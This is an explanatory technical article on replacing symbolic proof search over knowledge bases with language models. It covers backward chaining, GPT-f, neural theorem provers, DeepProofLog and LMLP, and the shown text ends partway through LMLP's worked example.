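# Language models as a substitute for symbolic proof search over knowledge bases

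## Proof search over a knowledge base, and the parts a language model can take over

A knowledge base is a stored set of facts, sometimes with rules, that a program can use as premises. The program can answer a question by finding a proof, a chain of rules and facts that leads from the knowledge base to the answer. Logic programming has produced such programs since the 1970s. Most of their computation goes into search, because several rules or facts usually apply at each step and most of them don't lead to a proof. Large language models, which produce text by predicting how it continues, offer another way to choose. After training on enough text, a model can write a plausible next step, or a whole chain of them, without trying the alternatives in turn. The benefit depends on which part of the older procedure the model replaces, and a small example is enough to show that whole procedure.

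### Facts, rules and chaining

The basic unit is the triple, a fact in the form subject, relation, object. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, use three members of a cartoon family to illustrate it. With two more relatives their example becomes a knowledge base of four facts and three rules:

```
fatherOf(Abe, Herb)
fatherOf(Abe, Homer)
fatherOf(Homer, Bart)
motherOf(Marge, Bart)

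grandfatherOf(X, Y)  if  fatherOf(X, Z) and parentOf(Z, Y)
parentOf(X, Y)       if  motherOf(X, Y)
parentOf(X, Y)       if  fatherOf(X, Y)
```

The first line is the triple (Abe, fatherOf, Herb), which means Abe is Herb's father. Single letters are variables, which can stand for anyone. Under the first rule, X is a grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. A knowledge base of triples is also called a knowledge graph because it forms a graph with people as nodes and relations as edges.

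To apply a rule, a program has to match the goal to the rule's conclusion, which is called unification. *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning* (Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes how Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, does this. The relation names and the number of arguments must be the same. The program then compares the arguments pair by pair. Two names match only if they are identical, while a variable matches any name and takes it as its value from then on. So parentOf(Z, Bart) unifies with parentOf(X, Y), with Y set to Bart, but motherOf(Homer, Bart) does not unify with motherOf(Marge, Bart).

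Backward chaining starts from the goal. The program looks for a fact or a rule's conclusion that unifies with the goal, and if it picks a rule, the rule's conditions become new goals. Rocktäschel and Riedel describe this as two functions that call each other. OR tries the different ways to prove a goal, any one of which is enough, and AND tries to prove all the conditions of a rule. To find Bart's grandfather, the program starts from the goal grandfatherOf(Q, Bart) and searches for Q as follows.

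1. Only the grandfather rule has a conclusion that matches. With Y set to Bart, it leaves two subgoals: fatherOf(Q, Z) and parentOf(Z, Bart).
2. The first fact that matches fatherOf(Q, Z) is fatherOf(Abe, Herb). Q is now Abe and Z is Herb, so the remaining subgoal becomes parentOf(Herb, Bart).
3. The rule about mothers turns this into motherOf(Herb, Bart), which matches no fact. The rule about fathers turns it into fatherOf(Herb, Bart), which matches none either. This is a dead end.
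4. The program backtracks. It returns to the last point where it had an untried option, the choice of fact in step 2, undoes the values it set there, and takes the next fact, fatherOf(Abe, Homer). The remaining subgoal is now parentOf(Homer, Bart).
5. The rule about mothers fails again, since the only mother in the knowledge base is Marge. The rule about fathers gives fatherOf(Homer, Bart), which is a stored fact. No subgoal remains, and the answer is Abe.

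The finished proof has four steps: the grandfather rule, the fact about Abe and Homer, the rule about fathers, and the fact about Homer and Bart. The search took eight steps, four of which tried an uncle and a rule about mothers that did not lead to the proof.

Forward chaining works in the opposite direction, starting from the facts. In the first round, the two parent rules yield four new facts (Abe is a parent of Herb and of Homer; Homer and Marge are parents of Bart). In the second, the grandfather rule yields grandfatherOf(Abe, Bart). The third yields nothing new, so the program stops. Answering the question required two of the five derived facts.

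Both procedures are sound, meaning that they prove only what follows from the knowledge base. Completeness, which means finding a proof whenever one exists, is harder to achieve. Prolog follows one branch to its end before trying another, and some branches never end. Suppose the knowledge base also defines ancestors, and its first rule for them is ancestorOf(X, Y) if ancestorOf(X, Z) and parentOf(Z, Y). The goal ancestorOf(Q, Bart) then produces the subgoal ancestorOf(Q, Z), which triggers the same rule and produces another such subgoal, and so on. According to *XSB* (2010), which describes a Prolog system with a remedy for such loops, ordinary Prolog can enter one before finding any answers.

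### A probability for the next step

Prolog takes its options in the order in which they stand in the file, and nothing in that order reflects how likely Herb is to lead to Bart. A next-step model supplies an estimate of this kind. It assigns to each candidate step a probability

p(step | goal, facts, partial proof),

given the current goal, the facts at hand and whatever the proof already contains. Training data come from existing proofs, which researchers cut into pairs of a situation and the step that followed it.

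Such a model can rank proof steps or sample them. Ranking suits a short, fixed list of possible steps. Arabshahi and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on traces of successful proofs to assign a probability, at each step, to each of the 228 facts and rules in a hand-made commonsense knowledge base. Their prover then tried the top five. It also accepted near matches between names, as do Rocktäschel and Riedel's neural provers, which compare learned vectors where Prolog requires identical symbols.

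In sampling, the model writes the step as text, which is necessary when the possible steps can't all be listed. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presents GPT-f, a system built at OpenAI that works in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Each proof step in Metamath applies an earlier theorem, substituting particular expressions for its variables. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, one step uses the theorem that A = C if A = B and B = C. The goal fixes A and C, but the useful value of B, 4 + 1, doesn't appear in it, and there are infinitely many expressions to try. In a family knowledge base, by contrast, the only candidates for a variable are the people in it. This difference matters a good deal for how far GPT-f's success carries over to knowledge bases.

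GPT-f keeps a tree of goals and a queue of those still open, and repeats one cycle. It takes the open goal with the best score and samples 32 steps from the language model. It removes duplicates, and a Metamath verifier rejects the steps that are invalid. Each valid step adds its subgoals to the tree and the queue. The search ends when it has a complete proof or after 128 of these expansions. The score of a goal is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the steps that led to it from the original theorem:

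score = log p(s₁) + log p(s₂) + … + log p(sₙ)

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A goal two steps away, with step probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, scores log 0.2, about −1.61. A goal one step away, with probability 0.3, scores about −1.20, so it ranks first.

When Polu and Sutskever compared models, they ran four searches per theorem, each with up to 128 expansions and 32 sampled steps per expansion. This allows up to 16,384 sampled steps for one theorem. For the final benchmark they allowed 32 searches of 256 expansions each. Their best model proved 56.22% of the held-out theorems, compared with 21.16% for the previous best system.

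The sum has a bias, which Polu and Sutskever noted themselves. Every further step adds a negative number, so deep goals sink in the queue and the search tends to spread out near the root. Six years later the scheme is still in use with a correction for this. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, apply it to seL4, an operating-system kernel whose correctness engineers have proved in the proof assistant Isabelle. They divide the sum by a power of the proof's length L:

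score = (log p(s₁) + … + log p(s_L)) / L^α

By default α is 1, which makes the score an average. The two-step goal above now scores about −0.80 and ranks above the one-step goal, which scores −1.20.

The system proved 77.6% of the theorems in three held-out sets. Sledgehammer, Isabelle's interface to automatic provers, proved 40.3% alone, and an earlier fine-tuned model that writes the whole proof in one pass proved 7.8%. The score does not account for all of this gain, because the system also repairs faulty steps and passes the most promising remaining candidates to Sledgehammer when the search ends without a proof.

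Both scores measure how probable the steps so far were and don't estimate what remains to prove. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) attributes failures on long proofs to this omission, because the search reaches its limit while working out the details of an intermediate claim that turns out to be useless. The paper instead proposes finding an outline of the proof first and filling in the details afterwards. On one benchmark this raised the longest proof found from 10 steps to 26, although the average gain in success rate over a step-by-step baseline in the style of GPT-f was only 3.9 percentage points.

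### How much search there is to save

The usual argument for guiding proof search with a model is that it reduces the number of steps to try. With five options at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences. A model that picks the right step 95% of the time completes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. Those attempts take thirty steps in total, whereas an exhaustive search may have to try nearly ten million sequences.

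The result depends on the number of steps. At twenty steps, the chance of success falls to 36% for one attempt and 74% for three, and at fifty steps to 8% and 21%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because a model that misreads a rule will probably misread it again on the next attempt. Finally, it assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt from the three.

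If a checker tests each step as soon as the model proposes it, the model can retry one step without starting over. Three tries per step bring the success rate for ten steps to about 99.9%. This holds only if the checker can recognise the right step, because a valid step can still be the wrong one to take, as the step from Abe to Herb was.

The figure of ten million also overstates the work of symbolic search, because it counts sequences as if a program never reused earlier results. *XSB* avoids the repeated work with tabling, which stores each subgoal with its answers and looks them up when the same subgoal comes up again by another route. Tabling also ends the loop in the ancestor example, because the program detects that it is already working on that goal.

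Tabling is especially effective for Datalog, a kind of logic program that has no function symbols and therefore only finitely many possible facts. The family knowledge base has five people and four relations, so the program can derive at most 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 distinct triples, however many sequences of steps exist. *Logical Conditional Preference Theories* (2015) gives the standard general results. For a fixed set of rules, the time to answer a query grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. If the rules count as part of the input, the worst-case time is exponential.

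A language model can save little search on a clean, finite knowledge base with a few simple rules, and comparing it with plain Prolog under a depth limit makes it look better than it is. The search space does blow up in Metamath, where expressions can grow without limit. For knowledge bases, the better arguments for a language model are that it can read facts and rules in ordinary English, cope with two names for the same relation, or supply a rule that nobody wrote down.

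### Proposer, checker and controller

Proof search involves proposing a step, checking that the step is valid, and controlling the search by deciding what to try next, when to backtrack and when to give up. In Prolog, a single program does all three. It takes candidate steps from a list of facts and rules, checks them by unification, and searches in a fixed depth-first order. In GPT-f, the language model proposes steps and the Metamath verifier checks them. The model shares control of the search with a conventional queue, which orders goals by the model's probabilities.

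Hou (2026), in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, uses separate components to propose proof steps, check them and control the search. At each point in a proof, a language model proposes short commands, typically three to eight. Hou calls the model a "probabilistic proposal distribution over local proof actions". The proof assistant Isabelle runs the commands and rejects those that fail. A beam search controls the process by keeping a fixed number of the best partial proofs at each depth. It ranks them mainly by how many subgoals remain and ignores the model's confidence. Because Isabelle checks every command, a poor model makes the prover slow or unsuccessful but not unsound.

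A checker that tests only whether each step is valid lets through valid steps that don't help the proof. He et al. therefore add tools that look for counterexamples, and discard any proof state that has one, since a false goal can't be proved. For one seL4 theorem about arithmetic overflow, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples, which left about 2,250 to pursue.

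A checker also needs something definite to check against. With a store of triples, it only has to look up whether the fact is present. If the premises are in English, someone has to translate them into logic first or rely on a second model's judgement, and a mistake at that stage can go undetected.

In the most extreme case, the language model does all three jobs. In chain-of-thought prompting, a few worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, and nothing outside the model checks that reasoning. The proposal that a language model can replace search over a knowledge base builds on this method, using the stored facts to constrain the reasoning.

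### Test sets and measures

Four test sets recur in this literature.

- **CLUTRR.** Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, generated short stories about invented families, from which a system must infer a relationship that the story leaves out, with optional irrelevant facts and with longer chains at test time than in training.
- **Countries.** This knowledge base of 244 countries, 23 subregions and 5 regions, which Rocktäschel and Riedel used, tests whether a program can work out a country's region from its subregion or its neighbours after the experimenters have deleted the direct fact and, in harder versions, some of the indirect ones.
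- **ProofWriter.** Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, offer questions over small sets of facts and rules in templated English, with proofs that range from a simple lookup to five levels of reasoning.
- **PrOntoQA.** Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated true-or-false questions about small hierarchies of real or fictional concepts, in English so regular that a program can translate a model's written steps back into logic and check each one.

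Accuracy, the share of right answers, is the obvious measure, but it is lenient because a guess at a true-or-false question is right half the time. Tafjord and colleagues compared an earlier system, PRover, with their own fine-tuned language model, ProofWriter. Both correctly answered 99.3% of the questions that need five levels of reasoning, but PRover produced an exactly correct proof for only 65.1% of them, compared with 86.4% for ProofWriter.

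The validity of the proof is thus a separate measure. Saparov and He check whether each step follows from what came before, whether it applies a single rule or skips some, and whether it helps reach the goal. Suppose that Fae is a carnivore and the question is whether Fae is herbivorous. The step "Fae is a mammal" may follow from the premises and still be what they call misleading, because it leads away from the goal. The 2022 models they tested, GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, were good at producing valid single steps but poor at choosing among them. When several valid steps were available, they sometimes took the wrong one and often never completed the proof.

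Irrelevant facts, missing facts and longer proofs all test a system's robustness. CLUTRR covers irrelevant facts and longer proofs. Sinha and colleagues found that a graph neural network with direct access to the symbolic facts generalised better and was more robust to noise than models that read the stories, including BERT. Some of a text-based system's errors may therefore come from reading rather than reasoning, and comparing it with a symbolic prover that receives clean triples mixes the two abilities. Crowdworkers under time pressure also did worse on longer problems, scoring above 70% on stories with up to three relevant facts and 40 to 50% on stories with more, while trained annotators with unlimited time solved every story.

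When a program cannot prove a statement, the closed-world assumption treats it as false and the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Tafjord and colleagues provide their questions in both versions. Under either assumption, a symbolic prover finds no proof if its knowledge base lacks a fact the proof needs. The commonsense prover of Arabshahi and colleagues completed none of its test tasks using only its own knowledge. When users could supply missing rules in conversation, it completed 15.61% with novices and 35.00% with people who knew the system. A language model may fill the same kind of gap with a guess from its training, which helps when the guess is true but is hard to detect when it is false.

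The resources used in proof search are commonly measured in prover steps (applications of rules and facts), calls to a language model, or money, which puts the first two on one scale. These measures can rank systems differently, because a model call costs far more than a unification, so a system that saves nine prover steps in ten can still be more expensive. Polu and Sutskever needed about 1,000 hours of GPU time to evaluate one 700-million-parameter model on roughly 1,000 theorems, or about an hour per theorem. He et al. report an average of 139.1 minutes per successful proof, but a few very slow theorems account for much of that average, and 58.4% of the proofs took ten minutes or less.

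## Neural theorem provers: learned matching with explicit search

Prolog cannot prove grandpaOf(Abe, Bart) from the family knowledge base above. The facts and rules imply that Abe is Bart's grandfather, but the rule uses the name grandfatherOf, so it does not unify with the goal. The neural theorem prover, which Rocktäschel and Riedel introduced in 2017, keeps Prolog's backward chaining but replaces the test for identical names with a learned measure of similarity.

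### Matching by similarity

The prover stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every relation and every entity. Variables work as they do in Prolog. Where two names meet, the prover takes the distance between their vectors and computes

similarity = exp(−distance)

Identical names have a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1. Similarity falls to 0.90 at a distance of 0.1, 0.37 at a distance of 1, and 0.05 at a distance of 3, but it never reaches exactly zero.

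A proof's score is the lowest similarity among its matches, and a query's score is that of its highest-scoring proof. If grandpaOf and grandfatherOf have a similarity of 0.90, the proof through Homer scores 0.90, because all its other matches are between identical names.

Taking the minimum match score penalizes long proofs less than GPT-f's product of probabilities does. Ten matches of 0.90 have a minimum of 0.90 but a product of 0.35. The minimum also doesn't reflect how many doubtful matches a proof contains. A proof whose weakest match is 0.70 gets the same score whether it has one such match or ten.

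### Why the number of proofs explodes

Suppose also that the vectors give Herb and Homer a similarity of 0.70, Bart and Homer 0.50, and grandpaOf and fatherOf 0.40. Three of the many proofs of grandpaOf(Abe, Bart) are then:

| Proof | Inexact matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather rule, fatherOf(Abe, Homer), rule about fathers, fatherOf(Homer, Bart) | grandpaOf with grandfatherOf (0.90) | 0.90 |
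| Grandfather rule, fatherOf(Abe, Herb), rule about fathers, fatherOf(Homer, Bart) | grandpaOf with grandfatherOf (0.90), Herb with Homer (0.70) | 0.70 |
| fatherOf(Abe, Homer) alone | grandpaOf with fatherOf (0.40), Bart with Homer (0.50) | 0.40 |

The route through Herb, a dead end in Prolog, is a complete proof for a neural theorem prover because the subgoal fatherOf(Herb, Bart) matches the fact fatherOf(Homer, Bart) to a degree of 0.70. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, gives a stranger example: the prover can match child(bob, an) with the fact mother(an, bob) by treating "child" as "mother" and each person as the other.

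A match fails outright only if the two statements have different numbers of arguments. All the facts in a knowledge base of triples have two arguments, so every fact and every rule's conclusion matches every goal at least a little. The prover does not use the same rule twice in one proof, and it stops at a fixed depth.

In the family example, if the depth limit allows all three rules to appear in one proof, five kinds of proof end in a single fact and nineteen kinds use the grandfather rule and end in two facts. With F facts there are therefore 5F + 19F² proofs. The four facts of the example give 324 proofs, while Prolog finds one for the same question about grandfatherOf. With the same three rules, the 1,158 facts of the Countries knowledge base would give about 25 million. Rocktäschel and Riedel described the basic design's computational limits as severe. To ease them, they ran proofs in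 parallel on graphics processors and followed only the most promising ones when computing updates, but they still called scaling to larger knowledge bases an open problem.

### Learning vectors and rules

The prover learns its vectors from the knowledge base. During training, it hides a known fact, tries to prove it from the remaining facts and rules, and adjusts the vectors to raise the fact's score. It also makes false facts by replacing entities in known ones, and lowers their scores.

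The prover can also learn rules during training. The user supplies a template such as r(X, Y) if s(X, Z) and t(Z, Y), where the unknown relations r, s and t start as random vectors. Training adjusts these vectors, and the user then interprets each one as the nearest known relation. On the Countries dataset, the prover learned with a confidence of 0.90 that if X lies in Z and Z lies in Y, then X lies in Y. It also learned that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour, with a confidence of 0.63, which is reasonable because that rule is only sometimes true.

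Much of the method's appeal is that people can read these rules. De Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, tested how reliably the prover finds them. They generated artificial data containing one known rule, gave the prover templates of the right shape, and repeated the experiment 50 times. With five relations in the data, the prover recovered rules with one condition in 48% to 58% of cases, but rules with two or three conditions in only 2% to 4%. It still separated true facts from false ones fairly well with these longer rules, so good predictions did not show that it had learned the rule.

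De Jong and Sha traced the failure to how proofs are scored. Training uses only the highest-scoring proof, and that proof's score is set by its weakest match, so each example adjusts a single pair of vectors. If a wrong proof scores highest at the start, training raises its score further and the right one never catches up. Keeping several lower-scoring proofs during training sharply improved rule learning, but it requires more computation, which the prover was already short of.

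### Exploring only the nearest facts and rules

Only the best proof determines the answer, so most of the others do not need to be computed. *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2018) therefore avoids comparing a goal with every fact. Its prover uses a nearest-neighbour index to find the fact whose vectors are closest to the goal, and ignores the rest. This let it train on 112,581 facts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. If it used every fact in a knowledge base of that size, the three family rules would produce about 240 billion proofs.

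When a single fact can prove a goal, the nearest fact gives exactly the right score, but it may not when the proof needs a chain of subgoals. For example, the subgoal fatherOf(Abe, Z) matches the facts about Herb and Homer equally well. A prover that keeps only the fact about Herb ends with a score of 0.70 and misses the proof that scores 0.90. In practice, Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues saw little difference between keeping one fact and keeping ten. Their results improved on Countries but fell on UMLS, a biomedical knowledge base, and they suspected that their approximate index sometimes missed the closest fact.

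The greedy neural theorem prover (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019, *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*) extended the idea to rules by expanding only those whose conclusions lie nearest to the goal. It also switched to an exact search for the nearest facts. The choice of rules is a heuristic, since a rule with a distant conclusion could in principle lead to the best proof. The prover learned its own rules on FB122, a set of 91,638 triples from the Freebase knowledge base. Proof search helped on test facts that follow from known rules, where the prover's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer) was 0.977, compared with 0.887 for ComplEx, a model that scores triples from vectors without any proof. On the other test facts, the prover reached 0.313 and ComplEx 0.329.

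The greedy prover could also use some English text. It treated a phrase such as "is a neighboring state to" as a relation, represented by the average of its word vectors, and learned rules that combine phrases with relations from the knowledge base. The entities in each sentence still had to be identified beforehand.

The same paper corrected an error in the 2017 evaluation that had made the original prover's results look better than they were. The prover's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.60 to 0.35 on Kinship, a knowledge base of family relations in an Australian Aboriginal community, and from 0.75 to 0.61 on Nations, which describes relations between countries. The figures for Countries did not change.

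### Producing the subgoals

Even a greedy prover has to store a list of rules and choose among them. The conditional theorem prover instead generates a few rules for each goal. Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, replaced the loop over all rules with a small neural network, the select module, which takes the goal and returns a rule in vector form.

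Their example is the goal that Rick is Morty's grandparent. From the vector for "grandparent", the module computes three others, one for the conclusion of a rule and two for its conditions. The variable positions are fixed, as in a template, so the rule has the form r(X, Y) if s(X, Z) and t(Z, Y). After training, r should lie near "grandparent" and both s and t near "parent". The prover then has to show that Rick is a parent of some Z and that Z is a parent of Morty, and it calls the module again if a subgoal needs another rule.

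The number of rules tried at each goal now depends on the number of select modules. On Nations, the conditional prover used two rules per goal, while the original had to try sixty. The select module is a proposer in the sense of the previous section, but it works on vectors, and soft matching against the stored facts still checks its proposals.

### Results on Countries and CLUTRR

In the Countries benchmark, a system must find the region of each of 20 test countries. The two easier versions need a rule with two conditions. The hardest, S3, needs a chain of three facts, from a country to its neighbour, to a neighbour of that neighbour, and then to a region. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if the system ranks every correct region above every wrong one.

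On S3 the original prover scored 56.7, with large swings between runs, and ComplEx scored 48.4. The version that keeps only the nearest facts scored 85.6, the best greedy version 91.3 and the conditional prover 94.8. Pruning therefore did not lower the score here, and it seems to have made training more stable. MINERVA, which learns to walk through the graph by reinforcement learning and has no theorem prover, scored 95.1.

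CLUTRR tests longer chains. Sinha and colleagues set up two training regimes, one with two or three relevant facts per story and one with two to four, and tests with up to ten. The provers received each family as a labelled graph instead of reading the stories. *R5* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tabulates the accuracy of the main systems alongside its own system. The LSTM (a recurrent neural network) and the graph attention network are baselines without proof search.

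| System | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts | 10 facts | 10 facts, after training on up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy prover | 49% | 38% | 32% | 31% | 52% |
| Conditional prover (linear version) | 98% | 97% | 94% | 89% | 95% |
| LSTM | 98% | 88% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Graph attention network | 91% | 54% | 54% | 45% | 68% |
| R5 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

When trained on stories with two or three facts, the conditional prover lost nine points as test stories grew from four facts to ten, while the LSTM lost 23 and the graph attention network 46. The greedy prover did worse than the networks that do no proof search. It failed to fit even the training stories, and its designers suggested that choosing a few rules outright is hard to train by gradual adjustment. De Jong and Sha's finding is consistent with this, since a prover that discards most proofs early has little chance to recover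 from a bad start.

The conditional prover's results depend on clean data and moderate chain lengths. Lu and colleagues also tested it on ten datasets from GraphLog, a collection of artificial worlds with different rules. These datasets have larger graphs and some incorrect training examples. The prover's accuracy ranged from 51% to 79%, below R5's on all ten. On a new dataset with little training data and chains of up to 15 steps, it scored 19%, compared with 57.5% for R5. R5 also searches explicitly. It repeatedly merges two neighbouring relations on a path into one, using a tree search with a trained network to choose which pair to merge.

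Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, suggest why such systems cope with longer chains. Each prediction rests on a single path of relations, which the system can combine in any order. This flexibility helps because some orders pass through a relation that never occurred in training. A network that reads the path from left to right may need the relation "great-cousin", while a different grouping needs only "aunt" and "great-aunt".

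Neural theorem provers are also limited by their reliance on one path. Suppose one chain of facts shows that region A either overlaps B or lies inside it, and another shows that A either lies inside B or contains it. Neither chain alone implies that A lies inside B, but together they do, and a prover that relies on the best single proof cannot combine them. Khalid and Schockaert built tests of this kind from spatial and temporal relations. Their graph neural network, which passes sets of possible relations along the edges instead of searching for proofs, handled these tests and also rivalled the provers on single-path problems.

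### DeepProofLog: a probability for each step

DeepProofLog (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, November 2025) returns to exact unification. It uses learned vectors only to set the probability of taking each valid step, not to decide whether a step is valid. A syllogism prover that keeps exact logic and uses a language model to narrow the search follows the same principle.

A goal here means the whole list of subgoals that remain, and a resolution step uses one fact or rule to turn that list into the next one. The system computes a vector v(G) for each goal G from the vectors of the relations and names in it. The probability of moving to a next goal G′ is

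p(G′ | G) = exp(v(G) · v(G′)) / Σ exp(v(G) · v(G″))

where the dot is the inner product of two vectors, and the sum runs over every goal G″ that one step can reach. The probability of a complete proof is the product of its steps. The success probability of a query is the sum over all its proofs, so here, unlike in the neural theorem prover, several proofs can add support.

Suppose the grandfather rule has been applied to the query grandfatherOf(Abe, Bart). The first subgoal, fatherOf(Abe, Z), matches exactly two facts, which leave either parentOf(Herb, Bart) or parentOf(Homer, Bart) to prove. Jiao and colleagues add the option of giving up at any step. If the three inner products are 1 for Herb, 3 for Homer and 0 for giving up, the probabilities are 11%, 84% and 4%. If the other three steps of the proof through Homer have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95, the proof has a probability of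 about 0.69. The query has the same probability because the route through Herb yields no proof and no other proof exists.

The system trains on queries labelled true or false. It treats a proof as a series of moves in a game, and completing one earns a reward of +1 if the query is true and −1 if it is false. Maximising the average reward makes the system more likely to prove true queries and less likely to prove false ones. The negative reward matters when a rule has exceptions. In Jiao and colleagues' example, a rule places countries where their neighbours are. Turkey borders Greece, which the knowledge base places in Europe, so the rule supports a proof that Turkey is in Europe. They label that query false, so training makes the system more likely to give up than to finish the proof.

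If there are few distinct goals, DeepProofLog computes the expected reward of each goal once and reuses it, much as tabling reuses answers, which gives exact results. Otherwise it samples proofs and improves its choices by reinforcement learning.

The gain in speed is clearest for the exact method. In one test, the system learns to add two handwritten N-digit numbers from images, with only the correct sum as feedback. At N = 15, DeepProofLog got 80.8% of sums right after 42 minutes of training, while the best competing exact system, DeepSoftLog, got 77.1% after about 22 hours. At N = 100, all six competitors exceeded the 24-hour limit, while DeepProofLog reached 37.8% in under two hours. It stayed within the limit because the program adds digit by digit, which keeps the number of goals proportional to N. The sampling method, which does not rely on this structure, got no sums right at N =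 100.

The gains are smaller on knowledge graphs, where DeepProofLog has to sample. Two such graphs are Family, with 19,845 facts and 48 rules, and WN18RR, a part of WordNet with 86,835 facts and 28 rules. DeepProofLog starts from the scores of RotatE, a model that rates triples by their vectors, and adjusts them with its proofs. Mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.968 to 0.986 on Family and from 0.833 to 0.834 on WN18RR, where another hybrid system reached 0.840. Jiao and colleagues ranked each true fact against 200 random false ones, which is easier than ranking it against every possible false fact, as Rocktäschel and Riedel did.

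The saving in search is more noticeable. On the Family test set, DeepProofLog evaluated 12,334 instances of rules and facts, while an earlier method that lists instances in advance needed 18,071 for proofs one level deep and 181,095 for proofs three levels deep. Jiao and colleagues did not compare it with a Prolog system that uses tabling, so the figures do not show how much a learned policy saves over good symbolic search.

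### What these provers guarantee and what they need

Neural theorem provers give up soundness. With the similarities above, the prover "proves" that Herb is Bart's father with a score of 0.70, because Herb resembles Homer. The score is not the probability that the conclusion is true, and the user has to choose a cut-off. The explanation at least shows where the doubtful match is. In one WordNet example, the greedy prover supported "Congo is part of Africa" partly by matching Africa with "African country", and its output listed the rule and the fact it had used.

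DeepProofLog is sound with respect to its rules, since every step is an ordinary resolution step. Its conclusions can still be wrong if the rules are wrong, and its probability measures how likely the policy is to finish a proof. None of these systems is guaranteed to find every proof. The neural theorem provers stop at a fixed depth, the greedy version discards distant facts and rules, the conditional version tries only the rules it generates, and DeepProofLog's sampling can miss a low-probability proof. DeepProofLog always works on the first subgoal, even when a later one cannot be proved.

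These provers all need facts in symbolic form, apart from the greedy prover's use of short phrases. They also need training on each knowledge base, because an entity or relation absent from training has no useful vector. CLUTRR is a partial exception because its test families have new members but the same relations, so the learned rules carry over. A new set of relations requires training from scratch, and the prover has to learn from examples even that "grandpa" and "grandfather" mean the same thing. A pretrained language model already has such knowledge. LMLP, in which a language model writes the proof steps, uses a symbolic reasoner only to supply its example proofs.

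## LMLP: a language model writes the steps and the knowledge base constrains them

LMLP ("language models as logic programmers") uses a language model pretrained on ordinary text, with no training on the knowledge base. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Evaluating Step-by-Step Reasoning through Symbolic Verification*. The model is given one example proof and writes the proof of a new query one step at a time. After each step, a program replaces the model's sentence with the most similar stored fact. The work first appeared at a workshop in 2022 as *The Impact of Symbolic Representations on In-context Learning for Few-shot Reasoning*, then at a conference in 2024. Its main claim is that LMLP, running on a small model, beats chain-of-thought prompting by more than 25 percentage points on family puzzles longer than the examples.

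### Earlier attempts to write a whole proof

Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, had already tried to replace the prover with a language model alone. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 300,000 CLUTRR examples with two, four or six facts. Each example was one text containing the story, the question, a proof and the answer. In a typical proof, Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson. Florence is Gregorio's sister, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter. At test time the model wrote the proof and the answer itself, with no rules to consult, and a script checked the written steps against CLUTRR's rules.

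The models did not learn to write valid proofs of lengths absent from training, even lengths between those they had seen. Forward proofs were easier to write correctly, but backward proofs led to better answers, probably because the first step contains the answer, where the model can find it. On stories in simple templated English, models that skipped the proof and wrote only the answer tended to do best. Most of the generated proofs were invalid, which may have misled the models that wrote them. Accuracy improved when Gontier and colleagues supplied the correct proof, but it still fell as stories grew, even though the model could copy the answer from the proof. On stories written by crowdworkers, nearly all the generated proofs were invalid.

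Chain-of-thought prompting removes the need for this training, but the model still writes the whole proof in one pass, and nothing constrains the proof to match the story. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a CLUTRR question about how Margaret is related to Charles. Its chain ran from Charles through Nancy, Elizabeth, John, Mary and George, none of whom is in the story. LMLP is designed to prevent this kind of error.

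### The algorithm

LMLP uses two pretrained models, neither of which changes during the experiments. The *planning* model, which writes the steps, is GPT-2 Large in the main experiments, a 2019 model much smaller than GPT-3. The *translation* model, Sentence-RoBERTa, turns each sentence into a vector so that a program can compare sentences by meaning. LMLP also uses a collection of facts and a set of example proofs, in which each proof comes with its rule in abstract form.

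Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with the query "Joseph's sister is Katherine". LMLP looks for an example proof of a *sister* relation and puts it in front of the query, which gives roughly this prompt:

```
Task: A's sister is C
Step 1: A's brother is B
Step 2: B's sister is C

Task: George's sister is Nancy
Step 1: George's brother is Dale
Step 2: Dale's sister is Nancy

Task: Joseph's sister is Katherine
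```

Suppose the knowledge base contains the facts (Joseph, brother, Henry), (Joseph, daughter, Ruth), (Henry, wife, Alice) and (Henry, sister, Katherine). The proof then goes as follows.

1. The planning model writes ten candidate sentences for the first step. One of them is "Joseph's brother is John".
2. The program collects the stored facts that start with Joseph, here the facts about Henry and Ruth.
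3. It compares each sentence with each of these facts and keeps the fact with the highest similarity. There is no John, but (Joseph, brother, Henry) is the closest match.
4. It appends "Joseph's brother is Henry" to the prompt in place of the model's sentence.
5. The next fact must start where this one ended, so only the facts that start with Henry remain. The model writes ten more sentences, and the closest match is (Henry, sister, Katherine).
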